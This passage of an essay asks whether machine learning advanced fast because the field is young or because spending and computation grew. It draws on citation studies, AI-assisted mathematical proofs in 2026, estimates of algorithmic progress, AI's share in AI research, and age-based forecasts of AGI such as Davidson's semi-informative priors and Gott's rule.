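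The citations fit this prediction. Chu and Evans measured the correlation between the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the ranking in the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They also called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. The share of disruptive papers was 49% for a subject with 1,000 papers a year, 27% for one with 10,000 and 13% for one with 100,000.

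Larger subjects are often older, so a stable list of famous papers could be a sign of maturity rather than size. Perhaps a new field tries several approaches until one works, and then grows because of it. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admit that they cannot rule this out directly. But they compared each subject with itself over time, allowing for its size and the calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing.

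Size and age both seem to matter, although "age" here includes anything else that changed over the years, such as better search engines. The effect of size is smaller than the raw comparison suggests. A hundredfold increase in size goes with a rise of 0.49 in the raw comparison, but only 0.18 in the adjusted estimate. Much of the difference must come from ageing or from differences among subjects.

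A young field can still suffer from its size. If a field doubles every 4.2 years, as NeurIPS submissions recently did, it becomes ten times larger in 14 years. On these estimates, its list of famous papers would settle about twice as fast as that of a field of constant size. New tools may be an exception. Infoproc's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the paper, argues that a tool can still spread quickly through a large field if individual researchers and small laboratories can easily check that it works. Its examples are deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR.

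In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a similar trend across science and technology in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They used the CD index, a measure of the same kind that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it and none of them cites anything in its reference list.

Under this rule, a paper whose reference list is missing from the database gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it, because later papers cannot cite anything in an empty list. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, concluded that such records drive the reported decline. They looked up 100 randomly chosen patents and papers that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 98% of the patents and 93% of the papers did have references in the original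 documents. If such gaps are more common in older records, the average score starts too high and then falls, even if science has not changed.

A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), points out that the critics' own corrected models still show a statistically significant decline for both papers and patents. This is evidence that disruptiveness fell, but not that it fell by much, since even a tiny decline can be significant in a dataset of millions. The reply also cites other studies that found a decline, including Kedrick and colleagues (2024), who studied 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016 and found that turnover in core concepts fell by about 16%. That is probably better evidence, because missing reference lists cannot easily produce a change in the concepts that papers use.

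Papers do seem to have become somewhat less disruptive, though the decline is likely smaller than the original index suggested. It is weak evidence about age, because the trend runs by calendar year and mixes fields of every age, and because a paper can be valuable without being disruptive. If an experiment confirms a good theory and makes it more precise, later papers that cite the experiment will usually cite the theory too, which makes the experiment count as less disruptive.

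### Genetics and mathematics

Some sciences have sped up long after they began. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when several botanists rediscovered them by breeding plants much as he had. The easy discoveries in genetics were still there 34 years later because almost nobody had been looking for them. Time alone had hardly any effect in this case, which is about as close as history comes to isolating that effect.

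Over the next half-century, geneticists mapped genes to chromosomes and found that DNA carries them. But John McCarthy still cited genetics before the DNA breakthrough as an example of a slow science. Progress sped up after 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. By 1966 biologists had deciphered the genetic code, and by the late 1970s they could cut DNA, join it and read its sequence. Part of the acceleration came from growth in the number of biologists. But the structure of DNA also showed how a cell could copy its genes, which made later discoveries easier by turning vague questions about heredity into chemical problems that people knew how to approach.

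Mathematics is thousands of years old, and in 2026 it advanced unusually fast. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used a Wikipedia list to help count solutions to famous open problems. Mathematicians solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. In 2026 there were 13, all with AI.

One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. As late as August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described it as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that maintain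 Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts. This conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that one can calculate from an n × n table of numbers. For the determinant, the number of additions and multiplications needed grows only as a power of n. The conjecture was that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, which has almost the same formula. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

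exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. Any fixed power n^k equals exp(k · log n), so this eventually overtakes all of them, although it grows more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n.

Neither the age of mathematics nor the number of mathematicians can explain a jump like this, because neither can have changed much between 2025 and 2026. Mathematicians' tools, however, changed a great deal. The sociologist Randall Collins considers new research technology central to rapid discovery in general.

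AI systems added effort to research, much as extra researchers would, since many copies of a model can work on a problem at once. But the costs suggest that the jump also came from higher productivity. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, after giving its model about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. Even the higher figure is only about a month or two of a mathematician's pay, although it leaves out the cost of building the model.

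How much mathematics advanced also depends on what counts as progress. Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would be more than 250,000 pages long. Pagel thinks the proof almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Some of the year's other results are easier to understand. Aaronson describes a faster method for finding the shortest way to connect all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. An OpenAI model supplied the main ideas, and three computer scientists then checked and simplified them.

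The mathematics of 2026 is consistent with the idea that researchers make the easy discoveries first, but it shows that which discoveries are easy depends on the tools. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before one of them did so with a new kind of help. Researchers using the new tools may again start with the discoveries that those tools make easy. OpenAI's model returned no result on about 3,600 of the problems it was given, and those are presumably harder for it.

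## Does youth explain the speed of machine learning?

Machine learning may have advanced quickly because it was young and full of good ideas that nobody had yet found or used. It may instead have advanced because its inputs grew, as laboratories hired more researchers and spent more on data and computation. These explanations overlap, since a good idea is often the reason someone spends the money, but they differ on when progress should slow. If unused ideas were responsible, progress should slow as researchers use them up, even if spending keeps rising. If growing inputs were responsible, it should slow when spending levels off, whatever the field's age.

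### What three researchers expected in 2015

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* contains notes from two interviews in the spring of 2015, when the funder was investigating machine learning. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was then a research scientist at Baidu, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford.

The three attributed recent progress largely to computing power and data. Researchers had learned that with enough of both, supervised learning could solve many tasks that people had thought extremely hard. For image recognition, they used convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of a picture, so a network that learns what cat fur looks like in one corner can recognize it in another. These networks were already more than 20 years old, but researchers now built much larger ones and trained them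 on large numbers of graphics processors, which were far more powerful than the computers of 1990.

The main idea behind the 2012 breakthrough was old, which is a problem for the simplest version of the youth argument. A defender can reply that the idea only has to have been unexploited for the argument to hold. But it matters why it was unexploited. The biologists who ignored Mendel's laws could have tested them at any time, while engineers in 1995 could not have trained the 2012 network at any reasonable cost. That gain became easy because chips had improved for decades, and the youth of machine learning had little to do with it.

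Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt also hoped for progress over about five years in translation, speech recognition and dialogue systems, among many other areas. Their example of a bad dialogue system was Siri, which might offer a flight to New Jersey to someone who wanted Bermuda, and could not take a correction. They expected other approaches, including reinforcement learning and learning from data with few or no labels, to matter more later, as researchers used up "the low-hanging fruit from supervised learning".

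A large language model first learns to predict text, which needs no human labels. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check. This produced the "reasoning models" of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

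The field therefore did not slow down when it moved on from its first easy gains. That somewhat supports the youth argument, since a field with many untried approaches can switch to another when one stops producing gains. But reinforcement learning was another old approach that became productive after other people had spent a great deal of money. It probably worked so well on language because developers could start from models already trained on an enormous amount of text.

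### How much the methods improved

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets researchers reach the same result with less computation. If last year's methods needed ten times as much computation as this year's to reach the same score, methods have improved tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that researchers can also use such a gain to get a better model from the same amount of computation.

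Hernandez and Brown estimated in 2020 that the computation needed to match the winning image-recognition network of 2012 had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 a year. Over the same period, the computation developers used grew by about seven powers of ten. Measured in powers of ten, better methods supplied a little under 40% of the combined growth, and extra computation supplied the rest.

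In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the factor of 22,000. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a fixed score. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined saving was a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of less than 100 at this scale.

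Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more at larger computing budgets. The main one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the ratio was about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017.

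A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the removable part of a model's error falls as a power of the computation C, with exponent a for the old method and a larger exponent b for the new one:

old error = A · C^(−a)  new error = B · C^(−b)

Let f(C) be the factor by which the new method reduces the computation needed to match the old method at C. Setting the two errors equal and solving gives

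f(C) = k · C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If 1 − a/b were 0.3, for example, f would double every time C grew tenfold. Budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the measured gain from one invention would rise every year without anyone having another idea. Someone who plotted efficiency against the calendar would see steady algorithmic progress, though much of it would be due to spending.

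Gundlach and colleagues extend their results to the budgets of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes a factor of 352. Dividing the budget better between model size and data, which developers did after a 2022 paper corrected earlier advice, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The long extrapolation weakens this estimate, because the largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023.

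Before 2017, nobody had found the idea that produced a 352-fold gain, and a defender of the youth argument could fairly say that this is what one expects in a young field. But the same idea would have produced a much smaller gain on a 2012 budget. The later changes to the network's design also look minor if we measure progress from the first transformers instead of from LSTMs. A field with plenty of easy discoveries left should probably have produced more than two large gains in that time.

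### Higher estimates, and what they include

Later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how much less computation later developers needed to match a given level of capability, and estimates a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so that others could easily match them with less. The commenter expected the method to give results similar to earlier work if such models were excluded.

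| Estimate | What later methods had to match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | An image-recognition score from 2012 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Error in predicting text | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Performance across many benchmarks | 6× |
| MIRI | Capability levels of recent models | 16–60× |

The estimates in this table concern different tasks, and MIRI's includes the training that follows text prediction, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. They therefore don't show an acceleration from 1.7 to 60.

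"Algorithmic" is also a loose word for what these numbers measure. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has far more effect than most changes to the algorithms themselves. The main exception is reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which also depends on data. If the paper is right, part of the apparent gain in ideas came from collecting and filtering text. The usual measures can also understate algorithmic progress. As chips get faster and developers link more of them together, engineers have to keep finding new ways to stop them from standing idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if engineers keep the chips as busy as before, these measures credit the whole gain to computation.

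The strongest recent statement that ideas drive progress comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also revealed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had supposed. One of his examples, recounted in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), is the series Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so the gains must have come from later training.

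The claim about computation covers most, but not all, of the year's models. A commenter in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still have used more for its most powerful ones. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers also need it for the experiments in which they discover better methods. A small final training run can depend on years of experiments that used a lot of computation. His evidence shows that the final runs did not have to get much bigger, but it doesn't show how much computation Anthropic used to find the ideas.

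### Is each researcher achieving less?

Estimates of research productivity account for that spending. Tamay Besiroglu applied the economists' approach to machine learning in his Cambridge thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found diminishing returns to research effort, much as economists have found in other sciences.

The later estimates support the same conclusion. If efficiency grew at a constant 2.5-fold a year while research effort doubled, productivity fell by half. If growth instead rose from 2.5-fold to sixfold a year, the rate of progress doubled on a logarithmic scale, but submissions to NeurIPS also more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. Productivity did not rise in either case, unless effort grew more slowly than submissions did.

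*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* presents evidence that the burden of knowledge Jones described is increasing in AI. Trends in the number of authors and references per paper are weak evidence for this, since customs for citing work and sharing credit also change. But a rising burden would be unsurprising in a field that publishes so much.

Economists who model the future of AI use a slightly different ratio. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives it as

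r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research inputs double. Efficiency that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles about every nine months, but r depends heavily on what counts as an input. If we measure inputs by NeurIPS submissions, which recently doubled every 4.2 years, r is about 5.5. If we use the computation behind notable models, which doubled about every six months, r is about 0.6. The first value suggests that discoveries are easy to find, and the second that each gain takes more and more computation. The true value is probably between the two, because research needs both people and computation, but nobody outside the laboratories knows the right mixture.

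Davidson also explains how to remove the effect of scale from r. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, and one in 2026 with three times as many. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the company will calculate an efficiency gain of 3.3. But some of that gain appeared only because the budget grew. To exclude that part, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain from ideas alone is 2.5. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because he guesses that companies compare models only some months apart, when budgets have not grown much. Budgets grew far more over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so the correction there is much larger.

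### When AI does the research

Since 2025, AI systems have taken over part of the work of improving AI, which is another possible cause of the field's speed. Laboratories give conflicting accounts of how much difference this makes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organizational investment.

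The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, gave AI more of the credit. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems help researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

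Both statements could be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so he may have been describing a change that came too late for the report. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. And AI could have been a major factor even if the pace stayed constant, because the extra help may have kept progress from slowing, as hiring did for Moore's law. The October finding is better evidence about pace because, unlike his remark, it compares the laboratory with its own past.

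AI could also write most of the code without speeding up overall progress by much. *My picture of the present in AI* works through an example in which AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but for the same reasons this does not mean that its models improve eight times as fast.

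Anthropic does seem to have sped up. According to AP (2026), the evaluation group METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the speedup was due to AI researchers.

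The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed in late 2025 because the company got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents then because they were not good enough. Each company sped up once and by a similar amount, which supports this explanation. If a second cause had added to the first, the leading models should have improved about four times as fast as before 2024. However, the data are sparse, and two different causes can have effects of the same size.

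Even if AI has had only a modest effect so far, it weakens any rule that ties a field's pace to its age. Such rules work, when they do, because a field's age roughly tracks how much research people have done in it. Human researchers take decades to train, and their numbers grow slowly. A laboratory can multiply its AI researchers in months by buying chips, and so may do a generation's worth of work in a few years. A young field could then have very few easy discoveries left, and an old one could suddenly speed up, as mathematics did in 2026. The burden of knowledge may also matter less, because a new copy of a model starts with everything the original had learned.

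More efficient methods could also let the same chips run more AI researchers. A common way to model this is

growth rate of efficiency ∝ S^λ ÷ E^β

where S is research effort and E is the efficiency already reached. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under steady growth r equals λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, S rises in proportion to E, and the growth rate becomes proportional to E^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The field's founding date appears nowhere in the formula.

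People disagree about whether the real process would behave like this. A central question, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If researchers can recognize the best ideas only in very large experiments, a shortage of chips will hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

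### Telling youth apart from rising inputs

The most useful test would be to train models with each year's best methods on the same small budget. If youth explains the speed, the newer methods should still do much better, and the yearly gains should shrink as researchers use up the easy ideas. If inputs explain it, most of the newer methods' advantage should vanish. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments close to this test for 2012 to 2023, and their results favour the inputs explanation. Laboratories could run the test for later years, and Davidson has asked them to publish the figures.

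Slower growth in spending would also be informative. If a laboratory's staff and total computation stayed level for several years while its methods kept improving at the old rate, rising inputs could hardly explain the improvement. Total computation matters here because a company can keep its final training runs small while using more computation for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computation and how much of their research is done by AI. With both figures, outsiders could begin to tell how much progress comes from better ideas and how much from more work.

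Comparing fields could also help. Benchmarks are one possible confounder, since *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) treats machine learning's reliance on them as a cause of its speed. The ideal comparison would therefore be between an old field and a young one with similar ways of checking results, after both had received the same new tools and money. If both sped up equally, their difference in age would have had no effect on the speedup.

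Any such comparison needs a sensible unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, so a rise from 130 to 140 points may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150. This makes it hard to tell even whether progress has slowed. For example, Radar Digital reports that METR estimated OpenAI's error in predicting text had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration. The fixed-budget test partly avoids this problem because it counts the arithmetic operations needed to reach the same result.

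## Forecasting from a field's age and early successes

A forecaster without a reliable measure of progress can still consider how long researchers have been trying to reach a goal, or what they have achieved so far. In AI, the goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. It forecasts AGI from the field's age and the effort put into it, starting from a much older rule.

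### Counting years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and worked out how likely this person should think another sunrise is. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The answer is his rule of succession:

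chance of a sunrise tomorrow = (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives 80%. Dividing sunrises by days would give 100%, which is too high after only three mornings. The rule adds two imaginary days to the person's observations, one with a sunrise and one without.

Davidson applies the rule to AGI by counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

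He doesn't believe this figure. By the same rule, the Dartmouth researchers would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success within ten years falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

His solution is to choose the starting chance instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first year of serious work will succeed, as judged before anyone has tried. Suppose we keep Laplace's one imaginary success and change only the number of imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n + 1/f). To find the chance of at least one success in the next k trials, we multiply together the chances that each one fails and subtract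 the product from 1. Almost everything cancels, leaving

chance of success in the next k trials = k ÷ (n + 1/f − 1 + k)

If f is 1/2, the formula is Laplace's rule. The table applies it to the ten years after the end of 2026, assuming that AGI has not arrived by then. The number of failures is 70 if we count from 1956, and 14 if we count from 2012, when deep learning became dominant.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in ten years, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
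|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule the start date matters a great deal, because past failure is the only reason for doubt, and a field that began in 2012 has had only 14 years of it. But if we expected the problem to take centuries, 70 years of failure are only slightly stronger evidence than 14, and the two start dates give almost the same forecast. A field's youth therefore matters to this kind of forecast only when the forecaster has a weak prior, or almost no initial opinion about how hard the problem is. Anyone who knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year has a stronger prior than that.

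### Davidson's forecasts

Davidson chose f by looking at comparable cases. He listed 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out, and reached a conservative estimate of 1/300. Mathematicians had solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He also argued that f should be below about 1/100, because a higher value would, by the same reasoning, predict implausibly many breakthroughs in the other transformative technologies that people are trying to build. He called all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The figure for conjectures, which he trusted least, also shows the danger of assuming a constant rate, because mathematicians sped up sharply when they got new tools in 2026.

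Someone could object that the count should start well before 1956, because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. With f at 1/300, moving the start to 5000 BC cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 amounted to 139 modern years, and the forecast rose to 3.1%.

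He then measured trials by research effort instead of calendar years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. If AI research grows by 11% a year and a typical field by 4.3%, AI has about 2.5 times as many trials a year as a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 years of ordinary research, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. This roughly doubles the forecast, to 8%. Counting this way gives AI a longer record of failure, but the forecast still rises because many more trials are expected by 2036.

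In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 10^11 between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. He considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for the largest training run of 2036. (Developers had already reached the lower figure by 2023.)

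| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He combined the three versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. He added that anyone who was sure AGI would not arrive by 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%.

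The report's most useful result is probably that, in its model, researchers' long failure to build AGI cannot by itself lower the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. People sometimes cite this failure as evidence that AGI must be far off. To get a lower number, a forecaster must have thought beforehand that AGI would take many centuries.

### Objections to the method

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model as a series of yearly attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. The objection is fair for the early years. The model makes the first year, 1957, the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but nobody could have built AGI then because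 so many other things had to come first.

Davidson tested how much this matters by building models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. He set them to give the same chance of success over the first century as the simple model. Their chances were much lower in the early years, but after about 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. So the unrealistic beginning does little harm to a forecast made now. The reader's other complaint, that nobody knows what f should be, is harder to answer, and Davidson concedes that f affects the result more than anything else.

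A more serious weakness is that the method ignores what AI can do. The report asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. This person would make the same forecast whether the best program could play noughts and crosses or help prove the Riemann hypothesis. In one variant, AGI consists of many independent tasks, and the forecast depends only on how many remain. If three remain, the forecast is the same whether researchers have completed none or 997.

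The calendar version shows how badly this can mislead. At the end of 2020, with f at 1/300, it gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. At the end of 2026 it gives 2.6%, because six more years have passed without AGI. But in those years AI went from GPT-3, an early large language model, to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so it would be very strange to conclude that AGI by 2036 had become less likely.

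Davidson wanted a starting point that people could adjust, and he said that the method isn't useful when better evidence is available. For example, nobody needs it to predict when an iPhone will be released if Apple has announced the date. It also isn't much use if we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as we can with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 he thought that direct evidence should lower the forecast for the next few years, since AI was nowhere near human performance at tasks such as running a company or conducting scientific research. AI now does a good deal of scientific research, so the same kind of evidence has begun to support a higher forecast.

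A simple calculation shows why such evidence outweighs the field's age. The two forecasters with f at 1/300, one counting from 1956 and the other from 2012, start at 2.6% and 3.1%. Suppose both judge that the abilities of today's systems are 20 times as likely to appear in a world where AGI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't (20 is an invented figure). Multiplying their odds by 20 raises their probabilities to 35% and 39%. Their different starting dates leave them only about four percentage points apart, whereas using 5 instead of 20 would put both below 15%. People can reasonably disagree about that factor, but their disagreement would be about what AI can do rather than the field's age.

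### The argument that what has lasted will last

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had another way to forecast from age. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed he was seeing it at a random moment in its existence. On that assumption, his visit had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the wall's life, which would make its future between a third and three times as long as its past, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

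By the same reasoning, something that has lasted n years has this chance of ending within the next k:

k ÷ (n + k)

Half of all such things should last at least as long again as they already have. Gott's formula is almost the same as Laplace's, which has one extra year in the denominator, and the two converge as the trials get shorter. Applied to the absence of AGI since 1956, Gott's formula gives a 12.5% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and Laplace's gives 12.3%.

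Gott's argument predicts a short future for anything young. It gives the search for AGI a better chance of ending soon if the search began recently, which seems to support people who expect quick results from a young field. But it also predicts an early end to deep learning's dominance, which an optimist about the field would not welcome. Based only on the 14 years since 2012, when that dominance began, the argument gives a 42% chance that the search will reach AGI within ten years and the same chance that deep learning will lose its dominance in that time.

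Davidson rejects the reasoning for most purposes because we usually know something about the kind of thing being forecast. For example, we shouldn't expect a month-old building to come down in another month, since most buildings last much longer. Gott's rule works better for things that have already lasted far longer than anyone expected, because their age is then stronger evidence than people's initial beliefs.

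A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the report, applied the idea of a random moment to people instead of years. If the number of people who wonder when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. NeurIPS submissions recently doubled every 4.2 years, which would give an even chance of AGI by early 2031. But neural-network publications were doubling every three years in the 1980s, so a researcher in 1990 could have used the same argument to expect AGI by 1993. K. Brad Wray's objection to Fahrbach, that every generation can make the same calculation when growth is steady, applies here too.

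### The first-step fallacy

Forecasting from what AI can do avoids these problems but assumes that the successes so far lie on the way to the goal. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the claim that researchers have all along been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so even a trivial improvement would count as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

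The monkey could have climbed the tree whether or not trees lead to the moon. A success is evidence that a method will reach the goal only to the extent that the success would have been less likely if the method were a dead end. Many early successes in AI were weak evidence by this test. Chess programs did not need the general abilities, such as planning and learning, that people need for chess, though it was natural to expect that they would. Their designers had supplied the intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that what researchers learned by building these programs carried over only to similar board games.

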